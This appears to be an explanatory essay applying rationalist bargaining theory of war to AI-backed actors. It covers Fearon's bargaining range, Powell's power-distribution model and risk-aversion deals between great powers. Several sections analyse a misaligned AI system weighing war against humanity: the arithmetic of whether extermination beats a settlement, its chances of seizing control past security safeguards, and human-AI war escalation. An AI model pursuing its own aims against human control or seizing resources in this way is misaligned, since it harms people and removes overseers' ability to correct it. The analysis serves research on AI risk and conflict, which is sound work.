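# Bargaining and compromise between powerful AI-backed actors as an alternative to all-out conflict

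## Why a costly fight leaves room for a settlement

Powerful actors that rely on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may come to compete for very large future resources. The central claim about bargaining between them is that they would do better to divide those resources by agreement than to fight over them, and would therefore tend to do so. The reasoning is older than the debate about AI. A fight uses up some of what both sides value, so some division should exist that leaves each of them better off than fighting. It is less clear whether they would find that division and stick to it.

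### The actors and what they contest

An *AI-backed actor* is a state, company or group whose power rests largely on advanced AI, or an AI system pursuing its own aims. One example would be a government whose armed forces depend on AI-designed weapons and AI-made plans. An AI system may also bargain on behalf of a person or organization, called its *principal*, as an estate agent does for a homeowner.

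In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein considers AI systems that have human-level power and goals that conflict with humanity's. The AI side might be a single system, a swarm of identical copies, or a union or corporation of different systems. Goldstein holds that these differences matter less than the parties' strategic situation, so the same analysis can cover them all.

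The actors can be contesting quite ordinary things. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) lists computing power, legal settlements, payment for the work of AI systems, and the contents of the document that sets how a jointly trained successor system should behave. The stakes can also be much larger. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, imagines the United States and China agreeing on fixed shares of future resources before either knows which of them would pull ahead. Forethought counts sunlight and other stars among the resources that could become valuable. Without a deal, each power would be gambling on a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let one actor dominate all the others. A state would have such a lead if it could disable every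 rival's weapons before the rivals could respond.

### The bargaining range

The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that to explain a war between calculating leaders, we must explain why they failed to agree beforehand. Any war harms both sides, so both would have done better to reach the same outcome without fighting, and they know this before the war starts. Many scholars had thought it was enough to say that each side expected to gain more than it would lose.

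He illustrated the point with two people who can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it. If they fight instead, each pays $20 and has an even chance of taking the whole sum, so a fight is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each of them. That $30 is the *disagreement point*, what each side expects to get if they reach no agreement, and neither will accept less. The *bargaining range* is the set of splits that both sides prefer to fighting, here those that give each person between $30 and $70.

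If the two people agree on $50 each, they have a *settlement*, an agreed division of what they contest, accepted in place of a fight. It is also a *positive-sum deal*, an agreement that leaves every party better off than its disagreement point. After each receives $30, another $40 remains to share. This *surplus* equals the two $20 payments they avoid by not fighting.

Both people in the example expect to profit from fighting, since $30 is better than nothing, but $30 is still worse than $50. This is why Fearon rejected the common explanation that wars happen when both sides expect the benefits to exceed the costs. Both sides can expect this even when a range of other outcomes would be better for both of them.

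The general version takes a few lines. Let the prize be worth 1, and let A win a fight with probability p. The winner takes everything. Fighting costs A an amount a and costs B an amount b, in the same units as the prize. Then:

- A's value for fighting = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − a = p − a
- B's value for fighting = (1 − p) × 1 + p × 0 − b = 1 − p − b

Now offer A a share x, which leaves 1 − x for B. If both value the prize in proportion to its size, A prefers the offer to a fight when x > p − a. B prefers it when 1 − x > 1 − p − b, which rearranges to x < p + b. So both prefer any share for A that satisfies

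p − a < x < p + b

and the range is a + b wide.

With costs of 0.1 each and even odds, a settlement can give A anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 of the prize. If A's probability of winning, p, is 0.8, the range runs from 0.7 to 0.9. The stronger side gets more, but the range is 0.2 wide in both cases because p cancels when one end is subtracted from the other. The range is cut short only when p is close to 0 or 1, since A's share can't go below 0 or above 1. At p = 0.95, a fight is worth −0.05 to B, so B would rather give up the whole prize than fight.

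The costs a and b are fractions of what is at stake, which matters for AI-backed actors because the prize could be enormous. Fearon notes that if two states have little to gain from beating each other, their costs count as large even when neither expects much damage. When the prize is enormous, even great damage counts as a small cost. In an illustration from Forethought, two powers each control 10 units of resources today, and the winner would control 10,000. A war that destroyed everything both of them now own would cost each side only 0.001 of that prize. At even odds, the range for actors who are indifferent to risk would run from 0.499 to 0.501. A settlement still exists, but a disagreement of one percentage point about the odds would be enough to keep the two sides from seeing it. The range could be wider if the war damaged the prize itself, or if the actors would give up part of the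 prize to avoid the gamble.

### What has to hold

The derivation is valid, so if its conclusion is wrong, one of its premises is false. The algebra uses assumptions about the costs of fighting, each side's odds of winning, whether the stakes can be divided, and attitudes to risk. Carrying out a settlement requires a further assumption, that both sides will keep to it.

1. **Fighting is costly to both sides.** This fails if an actor enjoys the fight, or its rival's losses, for their own sake.
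2. **Both sides agree on the odds.** This can fail through *private information*, what one side knows about its own strength or willingness to fight and the other does not, such as the size of a hidden arsenal. If each person in the $100 example is sure of winning, each demands at least $80, and no split provides that.
3. **The sides can divide the prize or draw lots for it.** This fails for a throne or a shrine when half is worth nothing to either claimant and neither would respect a draw.
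4. **Neither side is risk-seeking.** This fails if an actor would turn down a fair share in order to play for everything.
5. **Both sides will keep the agreement.** This fails when one of them would gain by breaking it and cannot make a *credible commitment*, a promise or threat that others have reason to believe its maker will carry out. A buyer who places the price with a neutral third party has made one.

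Fearon assumes only that there is some true probability of victory and that rational leaders know there is one, even if they disagree about what it is. There is then a range of settlements that both sides would prefer to fighting if they knew the true odds, though two optimistic sides may not see it.

*Risk aversion* means preferring a sure amount to a gamble with the same average payoff. An actor's *certainty equivalent* for a gamble is the sure amount that it values exactly as much as the gamble. A coin toss for $100 pays $50 on average, so someone who values it the same as $40 in hand has a certainty equivalent of $40 and is risk-averse. A risk-seeking actor's certainty equivalent would be above $50.

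Fearon compares a risk-seeking leader to a compulsive gambler, willing to keep betting until his own state is gone, and doubts that many leaders have been like this. But an AI system could be built to seek risk. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, describes an agent that thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of the brain's size. Half of all available matter gives this agent a quarter of the possible value, while an even chance at all of it is worth half. In Fearon's model, with even odds and costs of 0.1 each, fighting is worth 0.4 to this agent, so it needs a share of about 0.63 (the square root of 0.4) before it will settle. A risk-neutral rival will give up at most 0.6, so one such agent is enough to rule out any split that both sides would accept.

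Tomasik guesses that agents of this kind are rare. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (August 2025) gives some reason not to rely on that guess. If people deliberately choose how to use the resources of the cosmos, most of those resources will go to the preferences that take the most to satisfy, and these could include preferences whose returns increase with scale.

For convenience, Fearon also treats each side as a single decision-maker, though he grants that the leaders who order a war may collect its benefits while soldiers and citizens bear its costs. He calls this very important in practice but sets it aside. It deserves more attention where AI systems do the fighting, because a leader who sends machines may personally lose even less than one who sends conscripts. The value of a that governs the leader's decision could then be much smaller than the value for the whole country.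 A smaller a narrows the range of possible settlements, but some range remains as long as there is any positive cost.

A failed premise does not make war certain either. In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war happened is much like explaining why a tossed coin landed heads. On that view, the list of premises helps identify where war is possible but is of little use for predicting whether one will happen.

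### Prizes that do not divide

Suppose two peoples each claim the whole of a holy site. Full control is worth 1 to each, and anything less is worth 0. If each side has an even chance of winning a fight and fighting costs each 0.1, a fight is worth 0.4 to each. In theory the bargaining range runs from 0.4 to 0.6, but no division of the site has a value in that range. If one side gets the whole site, the other gets 0, which is worse than fighting.

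Fearon accepts that an indivisible issue could prevent a settlement, but doubts that many disputes are truly indivisible. States can usually pay each other or link one dispute to another. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Rivals can also take turns. The immediate dispute before the Franco-Prussian War was over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and in principle the two candidates could have alternated, with three years for one and one year for the other. Doubtless nobody thought of this, Fearon remarks, and alternating kings would have broken too many domestic conventions to work. He concludes that when an issue proves indivisible, the cause is usually domestic politics or a similar obstacle, and seldom the issue itself.

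A dispute over a holy site is hard to settle with the easiest of these remedies. Tomasik points out that offering money for something sacred tends to harden people against compromise, though they are more willing to give up one sacred value in return for another. If the two peoples have nothing else sacred to trade and will not take turns using the site, the remaining option is a lottery.

A and B could draw lots, with A's chance of winning the draw set at p. A would then expect p and B would expect 1 − p, compared with p − a and 1 − p − b from a fight. The lottery has the same odds as the war without the losses from fighting, so both sides should prefer it, even if the prize is indivisible. In the example, each side expects 0.5 from the draw and 0.4 from the war. Fearon mentions Mafia dons who apparently avoided destructive internal wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts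 among families. Powell (2006) argues that a bargaining range exists even when the prize is indivisible, contrary to Fearon's view that indivisibility can eliminate it. A lottery also helps with Tomasik's brain-builder, since an actor that likes to gamble should still prefer a lottery to a war that offers the same odds but adds losses.

After the draw, the loser holds nothing, and a fight is still worth 0.4 to it. Unless something has changed, it does better by attacking, and the winner could have foreseen this before agreeing to the lottery. An even split of a divisible prize avoids this problem as long as the odds stay the same, because each side holds 0.5 and a fight is worth only 0.4. A lottery settles the matter only if somebody can enforce the result or if the loser would lose more by defying it than it could hope to win. A Mafia family that loses one contract has more reason to accept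 the result than a people that loses its only holy site, because the family can hope to win the next contract.

Much of what AI-backed actors might contest looks easier to settle than this. Forethought imagines a majority with ordinary moral views taking the Milky Way, while a smaller group that wants the greatest possible total well-being takes every other galaxy within reach. Both groups would consider the result very close to the best possible. The same essay also describes a harder case, in which an actor might want more galaxy-sized works of art than its rival has. If the rival also wants to have the most, no division can satisfy both, however many galaxies there are.

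### From the study of war to writing on AI

The idea entered the AI literature through a dispute about how dangerous a power-seeking system would be. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would share certain drives, such as acquiring resources. Shulman (2010) replied in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* that the threat is smaller when a system might defeat humanity but cannot be confident of it. Such a system is less likely to succeed and also has less reason to choose conflict over cooperation. Its choice depends on how much it expects to get from cooperating, compared with attacking and winning or attacking and losing.

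Tomasik, whose essay draws heavily on Shulman's ideas, made the link to Fearon explicit three years later. His parties were ideologies racing to control the first artificial general intelligence, an AI system with broadly human abilities. He also identified a gain from compromise that Fearon's model leaves out. Two parties that care about different things can each concede what matters least to it, so a compromise can leave both better off than an even gamble would, even if the fight itself used up or destroyed nothing. Tomasik credits Fearon with placing the bargain at roughly each side's probability of winning, but Fearon's model gives only a range of possible bargains that includes that point.

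Later work considered more kinds of actors. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, covers destructive failures of cooperation among actors with very powerful AI. Goldstein applied Fearon's model to war between humans and AI systems and concluded that such a war is relatively likely, mainly because the two sides would struggle to judge each other's strength and to trust each other's promises. In 2025 Forethought examined bargains between groups with different moral views, and in its 2026 essay it examined the resource-sharing deal between great powers, which it considers among the most promising early agreements and also the least tractable.

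Optimism about AI-backed actors depends on whether systems capable of waging a ruinous war would also be capable of avoiding it. They might have ways to do so that people lack. One proposal is a *value handshake*, in which two AI systems merge by building a successor that pursues a weighted mix of their goals. If a system that wants paperclips has twice the power of one that wants staples, the successor might give paperclips twice the weight. Another is a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change in how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however the bargaining would otherwise have gone. For example, two litigants could agree that if their talks fail, a cheap arbitrator will impose exactly the verdict that an expensive court would have reached.

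The ability to make binding commitments can also do harm. DiGiovanni expects that advanced AI systems might make kinds of credible commitments that humans cannot. His model assumes that neither side has private information, but bargaining can still break down through *incompatible commitments*, which are binding demands that no division of the resource can satisfy together. If one system commits to demanding 50 percent of the resource and the other commits to demanding 70, each then carries out whatever it had planned for a breakdown, which may be a fight.

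## Whether comparable power makes a settlement more likely

The simple bargaining model gives no reason to expect a settlement to be more likely between equals, because the width of the bargaining range depends on the costs of fighting, not on the odds of winning. This differs from the common expectation that equals will compromise and the strong will take what they want. Equality could still make a settlement more likely by changing, for example, the cost of the war or how well each side can judge the odds.

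### What equality changes

A war between equals will often be long. Suppose a strong state could overrun a weak neighbour in a week, and each would lose the equivalent of 0.02 of the prize. The range of splits that both prefer to war is then 0.04 wide. If two equal states would fight for years and lose 0.15 each, the range is 0.30, so they can disagree quite a lot about the odds of winning and still find a split that both accept. This is probably the best reason to expect equals to settle. It is weaker when the prize is enormous, because the losses from even a ruinous war are then only a tiny fraction of the prize.

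Equality also makes the winner harder to predict. Suppose each side estimates its chances by running 100 simulated wars. If the true odds are even, the estimate will typically be off by about 5 percentage points. If one side would win 99% of the time, the typical error is only about 1 point. Equal rivals are therefore more likely to both be too optimistic, and if their combined optimism exceeds the combined costs of fighting, no split will look better than war to both. *Information, Power, and War* (Reed 2003) models a challenger who does not know the least that a defender would accept. Its formal and statistical results both indicate that this uncertainty is greatest when power is nearly equal, which makes militarized conflict more likely.

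Uncertainty about who would win can also encourage a settlement if both sides recognise it. An actor that dislikes risk will give something up to avoid a gamble, and it gains most from doing so when the odds are even. But if the uncertainty lets each side believe it is the stronger one, a settlement becomes harder to reach.

Comparable power also means neither side has to settle for a small share, so anyone who wants the future divided among many groups has a reason to favour it, even if it does nothing to prevent wars.

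### Balance or preponderance

Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about whether peace is more likely when power is evenly spread. The balance-of-power school, which includes Hans Morgenthau and John Mearsheimer, expects fewer wars under an even spread because each state then has to restrain its demands. The preponderance school, which includes A. F. K. Organski and Geoffrey Blainey, expects fewer wars when one side is much stronger. Organski reasoned that the stronger side can get what it wants without fighting and the weaker side would be foolish to fight.

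Powell (1996) points out in *Stability and the Distribution of Power* that each school focuses on only one of two opposing effects. When one side grows weaker, it becomes more likely to accept any particular demand, but the other side knows this and demands more. The school that focuses on the first effect expects preponderance to bring peace, while the school that focuses on the second expects war.

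To weigh the two effects, Powell modelled two states, A and B, that take turns proposing how to divide a territory. A state can accept the other's proposal, make a counteroffer or attack. Both states know p, A's chance of winning a war, but neither knows how serious the other would consider the losses from fighting. The model also includes q, the share of the territory that A already holds.

Powell calls a state dissatisfied if it expects more from fighting than from its present share. At most one of the two states can be dissatisfied (as long as neither is risk-seeking), because their present shares add up to the whole territory and their expected gains from a costly war add up to less. If neither is dissatisfied, neither can credibly threaten war and nothing changes. If one is dissatisfied, the other must decide how much to offer without knowing how much is enough.

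Suppose A has an even chance of winning but holds only 20 percent of the territory. Both states are indifferent to risk, and B believes that A's cost of fighting is equally likely to be anything from zero to the value of the whole territory. To be certain of peace, B would have to raise A's share to 50 percent, which would satisfy A even if fighting cost it nothing.

Suppose B's own cost is 0.6, so a war is worth 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 to it. If B offers A only 30 percent, A attacks if its cost is below 0.2, which has a probability of 20 percent. B's expected payoff is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × (−0.1) = 0.54. This is more than the 0.5 B would get by offering half, so B accepts the risk of war. If B's cost were only 0.2, it would do best to offer only the present 20 percent and accept a 30 percent risk.

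Averaged over all the costs that B might have, the probability of war depends only on the gap between A's power and A's present share:

- gap g = |p − q|
- probability of war = g − g² if g is at most 0.5
- probability of war = 0.25 if g is larger

| A's chance of winning | A's present share | Gap | Probability of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
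| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.24 |

Equal power is safe in the top row of the table but dangerous in the second. A nine-to-one advantage is as safe as the equal power in the top row if the stronger state already holds nine-tenths of the territory. The maximum of 0.25 depends on the assumption about the costs of fighting. The zero is more robust, because Powell shows that war is least likely when each state's share of the territory matches its share of power, whatever the two states believe about each other's costs, provided that neither is risk-seeking.

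The result depends on how the states bargain. Fearon earlier found that the distribution of power made no difference to the probability of war, but in his model one state seizes something and the other must either accept the loss or fight. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman found war least likely when power was uneven. They took the size of each state's demand as given, reasoning that domestic politics might determine it. In Powell's model, a state chooses its demand by weighing a better deal against a higher risk of war, which seems the more natural assumption for an AI-backed actor that plans carefully.

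In Powell's account, the risk of conflict between AI-backed actors depends on the gap between each side's share of power and its share of the benefits. Two governments with equally capable AI systems could still fight if an old treaty gave one of them 80 percent of some shared resource, because the other could expect to get more by fighting. An AI system with its own aims may be in a more extreme position, because it would start out owning nothing. If it came to have an even chance of defeating its human rivals and still owned nothing, the gap would be 0.5, where the risk in Powell's example is highest.

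The model assumes that power is fixed and that the terms of an agreement do not make either side stronger. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI, because computing power is a source of strength as well as something to bargain over.

### What past wars show

Statistical studies have supported almost every position. Among the studies in Powell's survey of work up to the mid-1990s, Siverson and Tennefoss found an even distribution of power more peaceful, while Kim and Moul found the opposite. Singer, Bremer and Stuckey found that equality went with peace in the nineteenth century and with war in the twentieth. Maoz found no significant relationship, and Mansfield found war least likely when power was either very even or very uneven.

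*Dangerous Dyads* (Bremer, 1992), one of the best-known studies, covers every pair of states from 1816 to 1965 and relates seven characteristics of a pair to the outbreak of war. Taken one at a time, the characteristics were mostly related to war as expected, and states of roughly equal power were more likely to fight. Bremer then analysed them together and found that the most important condition was sharing a border or lying close together, followed by having no alliance, lacking an advanced economy and lacking democracy. Neither state being overwhelmingly more powerful came fifth of six, ahead only of the presence of a major power.

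Power therefore mattered, but less than geography or alliances. The finding also concerns overwhelming preponderance, so it is not evidence that a modest lead keeps the peace.

A dataset of this kind contains the same pairs of states year after year, so France and Germany in 1901 are not independent evidence from France and Germany in 1900. *Dangerous Dyads Revisited* (Buhaug 2005) re-examined Bremer's analysis with newer data and this problem in mind, and cast doubt on whether democracies are peaceful. The problem is serious for power because the relative strength of two states changes slowly.

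Gibler's *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict* argues that equally powerful pairs of states are often neighbours with a shared history, who may have plenty of other reasons to quarrel. States tend to enter the international system in regional clusters, and neighbours that became states under similar conditions tend to develop in similar ways, so their relative power changes little. Gibler tried several measures of these conditions, and controlling for any one of them removed the statistical link between parity and the start of militarized disputes from 1816 to 2001. He also found no link between parity and war over the same period.

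This is a strong challenge to the claim that equality causes war, but it doesn't support the claim that equality causes peace. Powell suggests that the earlier results also conflict because most of the studies left out how satisfied each state was with what it had. If stronger states usually hold more already, comparing power alone mixes up the effect of power with the effect of the gap between power and possessions. That gap is hard to measure, though. For states indifferent to risk, using Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman's measure amounts to assuming that every pair starts from an even split.

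### How often rivals settle

Goldstein observes that most strategic conflicts do not end in violence, and the record of disputes between states supports this. The Correlates of War project has catalogued cases since 1816 in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another, and roughly one in twenty became a war.

That rate is calculated per dispute. It would be far lower if we counted all pairs of states in all years, because most pairs have nothing to fight about, and far higher if we counted only crises in which both sides had mobilised. None of these figures is the probability that two AI-backed actors competing for an enormous prize would go to war.

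Selection effects make the figure even harder to interpret. The catalogue includes a dispute only after someone has threatened or used force, so it omits the bargains that states struck quietly beforehand and makes settlement look rarer than it is. But a dispute that ends without war has not necessarily ended in a settlement, since one side may have backed down or both may have let the matter drop.

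It also distorts comparisons between equal and unequal pairs. A weak state will often give way before a strong one has to threaten it, and nothing will appear in the record. The unequal disputes that do appear will tend to be those in which the weak state was unusually stubborn or the strong state unusually greedy, so they are a poor guide to the usual effects of inequality.

Even after a war has started, agreement is common between states, but it is much less common in civil wars. Barbara Walter, in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997), reported that 55 percent of interstate wars between 1940 and 1990 ended through negotiation, compared with 20 percent of civil wars. Both figures cover only cases in which bargaining had already failed once. An agreement can also be close to a surrender, so the 55 percent figure doesn't measure how often the losers did well.

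The lower figure may be more relevant to a conflict between people and AI systems. Goldstein thinks such a conflict could be a civil war, with AI systems operating inside existing states and holding fewer rights and resources than the humans there. He compares the two sides to ethnic groups that share a country.

### When one side is far stronger

A settlement can exist even when one side would almost certainly win, but it may be worth very little to the loser. If A is the stronger side, it will accept no less than p − a, its value for fighting. The most that B can get is the remainder:

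B's largest possible share = 1 − (p − a) = 1 − p + a

Suppose A has a 99.9 percent chance of winning a war, and fighting would cause it losses worth 0.05 percent of the prize. A settlement can then give B at most 0.15 percent of the prize, made up of 0.1 percent from B's chance of winning and 0.05 percent from the losses B's resistance would impose on A. If A bargains well, it will offer less.

Matthew Barnett of Mechanize, a company that makes training environments for AI models, argues that a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with humanity's) would be more likely to negotiate with humans than to exterminate them. He argues that war would leave the AI worse off than a deal would, and he sees no good reason to expect the usual obstacles to a deal, such as uncertainty about the other side's strength or an inability to make commitments. He puts the probability that misaligned AI directly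 causes human extinction at about 5 percent, assuming that AI as significant as the Industrial Revolution arrives this century. He also suggests that people might still be well off with about 0.01 percent of all resources, though this isn't his central estimate of what they would get.

The formula supports part of this. As long as the AI would lose something by going to war, there is some offer it should prefer to fighting. A tiny share of a huge prize could also be worth a lot. In Forethought's illustration, 0.15 percent of the winner's 10,000 units is 15, which is more than either power controls today.

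However, people have to live on their share from the beginning, and distant resources can't feed them this year. In the early period, an AI system with its own aims would badly want the same land, energy and materials that people need, because any delay to its expansion reduces what it can eventually reach. If all eight billion people lived as densely as the population of Bangladesh, about 1,300 per square kilometre, their homes alone would take up roughly 4 percent of the world's land. Agriculture currently uses about a third.

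Suppose that keeping everyone alive takes 4 percent of what is being contested, and that the AI again has a 99.9 percent chance of winning. A deal that does this requires 1 − p + a to be at least 0.04, so a would have to be at least 0.039. That means the AI would have to lose nearly 4 percent of everything at stake in exterminating humanity. If it would lose less than that, it would do better by fighting than by accepting any deal that kept everyone alive. A deal that kept a few people alive might still be possible, and it would count as a negotiated settlement, but few of us would regard it as a success.

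People could try to make war less worthwhile for an AI by preparing to destroy resources if it attacked them, but they probably couldn't destroy enough. Even using every nuclear weapon on Earth might not be enough once the AI's hardware was widely dispersed. However, an AI that cared somewhat about people might give them more than their bargaining position would force it to.

Barnett may be right that negotiation is likely but still be too optimistic about the result. His 5 percent estimate is the probability of extinction, so it leaves out settlements that most people would find disastrous.

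The same arithmetic is encouraging while AI systems are the weaker side. If good security left a misaligned system only a 5 percent chance of seizing control, and its expected losses from trying equaled 1 percent of the value of control, it should accept any settlement worth more than 4 percent of that value. Better safeguards would lower this threshold further.

### War between humans and AI systems

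Goldstein's argument concerns a middle range of power in which neither side can overwhelm the other. He excludes much weaker AI systems because they pose little threat. He also excludes vastly stronger ones, because the losses from fighting shrink as the disparity grows, and bargaining models don't explain conflicts as unequal as people stepping on anthills. Readers of Goldstein's introduction objected that AI may only briefly have human-level power before becoming much more powerful, and that neither humanity nor AI would be a unified party. He replied to the second point that it's enough for one AI system, or several acting together, to gather enough power to compete with states. The first objection seems more serious, because if AI systems pass quickly through the middle range, his analysis will apply only for a short time, although bargains made during that time could matter a great deal.

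Within this range, Goldstein rejects Barnett's view that the two sides could easily judge each other's strength. Nobody knows how to turn a score on a multiple-choice test into a probability of winning a war. Humans and AI systems have never fought a war with each other, and they might fight over information and control of networks, using unproven weapons. Biological weapons might not harm AI systems at all. AI systems also behave unpredictably in circumstances unlike those of their training and testing.

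Goldstein doubts that both sides would arrive at the same estimate of their chances of victory. If they did, their uncertainty would not matter much. But they may analyse the same evidence by different methods, and both may bluff. Many people may also assume that an AI system can never be more than an obedient tool. Someone who believes this will put humanity's chance of victory at 100 percent and see no need to bargain.

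He adds that AI systems are likely to keep growing stronger, which makes an agreement hard to trust. He is also concerned that a war with AIs might be hard to limit. Human enemies often limit their wars by observing conspicuous boundaries that each expects the other to respect, such as coastlines or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. The economist Thomas Schelling, who developed this idea, called these boundaries focal points. They work best when both sides have something similar to lose, but an AI side may have no civilians, and its data centres may be in human cities.

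Goldstein models the problem as a game in which each side chooses limited or total war. Each side gets 0.4 if both choose limited war and 0.1 if both choose total war. If only one side chooses total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, limited war is the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is more likely than not to choose it too.

This argument better explains why a war might escalate than why one would begin. If both sides foresee that a war would become total, they should expect it to be more destructive, which widens the range of settlements that both would prefer to fighting. The difficulty of judging strength threatens a settlement more directly.

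Many of Goldstein's remedies follow from these causes. People could measure the military capabilities of AI systems more carefully, run war games and limit how fast the systems improve. They could create symmetry by giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica. He also revives the physicist Leo Szilard's idea of a published price list, which might match each human city with a particular computing cluster. Some of the proposals conflict. A separate AI state would give people someone to negotiate with, but Goldstein also considers keeping AI systems diverse and attached to different countries, to make it harder for them to act together.

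His proposal with the legal scholar Peter Salib, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), is to let AI systems own property and make enforceable contracts. They begin with a game in which humanity and a moderately powerful AI each choose whether to attack the other or leave it alone:

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humanity alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humanity attacks** | 1,000 each | Humanity 5,000, AI 0 |
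| **Humanity leaves AI alone** | Humanity 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other side holds back, it gets 5,000 by attacking instead of 3,000, and if the other side attacks, it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. So both attack and get 1,000, though both would prefer peace. Offering a better division doesn't help, because peace produces 6,000 in total, and no division of that can give both sides the 5,000 each could get from a successful surprise attack.

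Property and contracts are meant to change these payoffs. An AI system that can sell its work and keep the proceeds has more to gain from continued peace, and so do the people who buy from it. If trade made peace worth more than a surprise attack, each side's best response to a peaceful partner would be to stay peaceful too. Attacking would still be the best response to an attack, so each side would also need some confidence that the other did not intend to attack.

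A further reason to consider such rights, suggested by Powell's model, is that they would give AI systems a share of existing resources, narrowing the gap between what they have and what they might hope to take. But an AI system could spend its earnings on more computing power, in which case the settlement itself would make it stronger. The rights would also depend on courts that both sides obey, which is plausible in the middle range but much less so once one side can ignore the courts with little harm to itself.

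## The argument from not knowing who would win

Forethought's proposed deal between the United States and China depends on neither country knowing who would win. While that is uncertain, each may prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble, but once one of them has clearly won, it no longer has this reason to share. Insurance works the same way, since a homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a deal only while neither knows whether lightning will strike the house.

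### The premises and the numbers

The argument has five premises:

1. If the two powers make no deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage and take nearly everything, and both know this.
2. Neither knows which of them it will be, but they agree on the odds.
3. Both are risk-averse about how much they end up with.
4. They can divide the resources in any proportion they like.
5. Both will keep the deal once they have made it.

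If all five premises are true, at least one division is better for both powers than the gamble. The last premise is a big assumption, because whoever pulls ahead will be tempted to break the deal. But we can ask whether the two sides would want a deal before asking whether they would keep it.

In Forethought's example, the winner ends up with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1. Each power values r units at log10(r), so every tenfold increase is worth the same to it. Going from 1 unit to 10 matters as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. On this scale 1 unit has a value of 0 and 10,000 units have a value of 4. If p is the chance that the United States wins, the expected values without a deal are:

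- United States: p × 4 + (1 − p) × 0 = 4p
- China: (1 − p) × 4 + p × 0 = 4(1 − p)

Each power's certainty equivalent is the sure amount whose logarithm equals its expected value:

- United States: 10^(4p)
- China: 10^(4(1 − p))

At even odds both come to 10², or 100 units. Each power would rather have 101 units for certain than an even chance of 10,000, even though the gamble pays about 5,000 on average. The two of them need only 200 units between them to prefer a deal, so 9,800 remain to share. In general:

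surplus = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p))

| Chance that the US wins | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus | Surplus as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | 98% |
| 0.9 | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 | 60% |
| 0.95 | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 | 37% |
| 0.99 | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 | 9% |

Some deal exists in every row, but the terms get worse for the weaker side. Both powers would accept an even split as long as p is between about 0.08 and 0.92. When p is 0.99, the United States would refuse anything under 91 percent.

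### Why waiting is costly

Forethought also argues that the expected surplus shrinks with delay, whatever the odds are today. If both powers reason well from the same information, they can't expect p to move in any particular direction, because they would already have adjusted it. It could still move either way. The surplus falls faster as the odds move away from even than it rises as they move back, so the possible losses outweigh the possible gains. (In mathematical terms, the surplus is a concave function of p. Its second derivative, −16 (ln 10)² (10^(4p) + 10^(4(1 − p))), is always negative.)

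Suppose p is 0.8 today and in a year will be either 0.6 or 1.0, with equal chance, so its average is still 0.8. Today's surplus is 8,409 units. It would rise to 9,709 if p fell to 0.6, but if p rose to 1.0 there would be nothing left to bargain over. (The formula gives −1 there, because the loser would have kept its single unit without a deal.) Waiting a year therefore reduces the average surplus to about 4,854 units, a loss of more than 40 percent.

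The leading power might want to wait anyway. Suppose the two always split the surplus evenly, which is one possible rule. A deal today would give the United States 5,789 units and China 4,211. If they wait, the United States gets either 5,106 or 10,000 units, a gamble it values the same as a certain 7,145. China gets either 4,894 units or 1, a gamble it values the same as a certain 70.

China can solve this problem by offering the United States better terms now, such as 7,500 units. The United States would then do better than by waiting, and China would keep 2,500 units instead of a gamble worth 70. Forethought argues more generally that the weaker side can compensate the stronger one out of the surplus that delay would destroy. Both should therefore prefer an early deal, though the weaker side may have to concede a lot to get it.

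Forethought also favours early deals for a reason that doesn't depend on what the two powers want. A deal made while each has a roughly even chance of winning would leave neither in sole control of the future. People could then compare two systems and perhaps leave one for the other, which they couldn't do under a single autocrat.

### How much depends on risk aversion

In this model, the contest between the two powers destroys nothing. They end up with 10,001 units between them without a deal and divide 10,000 with one, so the entire surplus from a deal comes from risk aversion.

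With these same stakes, risk-neutral actors whose only reason to settle was the costs of war had a bargaining range of just 0.499 to 0.501. Logarithmic values widen that range to between 0.01 and 0.99. The worry that cosmic prizes leave almost no room for agreement therefore applies in full unless logarithmic values are realistic.

The size of the surplus also depends on details that Forethought chose for illustration. If the powers valued resources by their square root, a milder form of risk aversion, each would want about 2,550 units at even odds, and the surplus would fall from 98 percent to 49 percent. If the loser kept 100 units instead of 1, two powers with logarithmic values would each want 1,000, leaving a surplus of 80 percent. If the loser kept nothing, the model would break down, because the logarithm falls without limit as resources approach zero. A power with such values would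 accept any share, however small, to avoid a small chance of losing everything. It is hard to believe that a real government would do this.

### Linear values, gamblers and over-confidence

An actor has *linear* values if each additional unit is worth as much to it as the last. At even odds, it would want slightly more than 5,000 units to give up the gamble. Two such actors would want 10,001 between them, so there is no surplus. They might still settle to avoid the costs of a war, but uncertainty about who would win gives them no reason to.

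If only one of the two actors has linear values, they can still make a deal. The linear actor needs at least about 5,000 units and its logarithmic rival needs at least 100, which leaves 4,900 to bargain over. However, the linear actor will never accept less than it would win on average by fighting, while its rival might have to accept much less than its own average.

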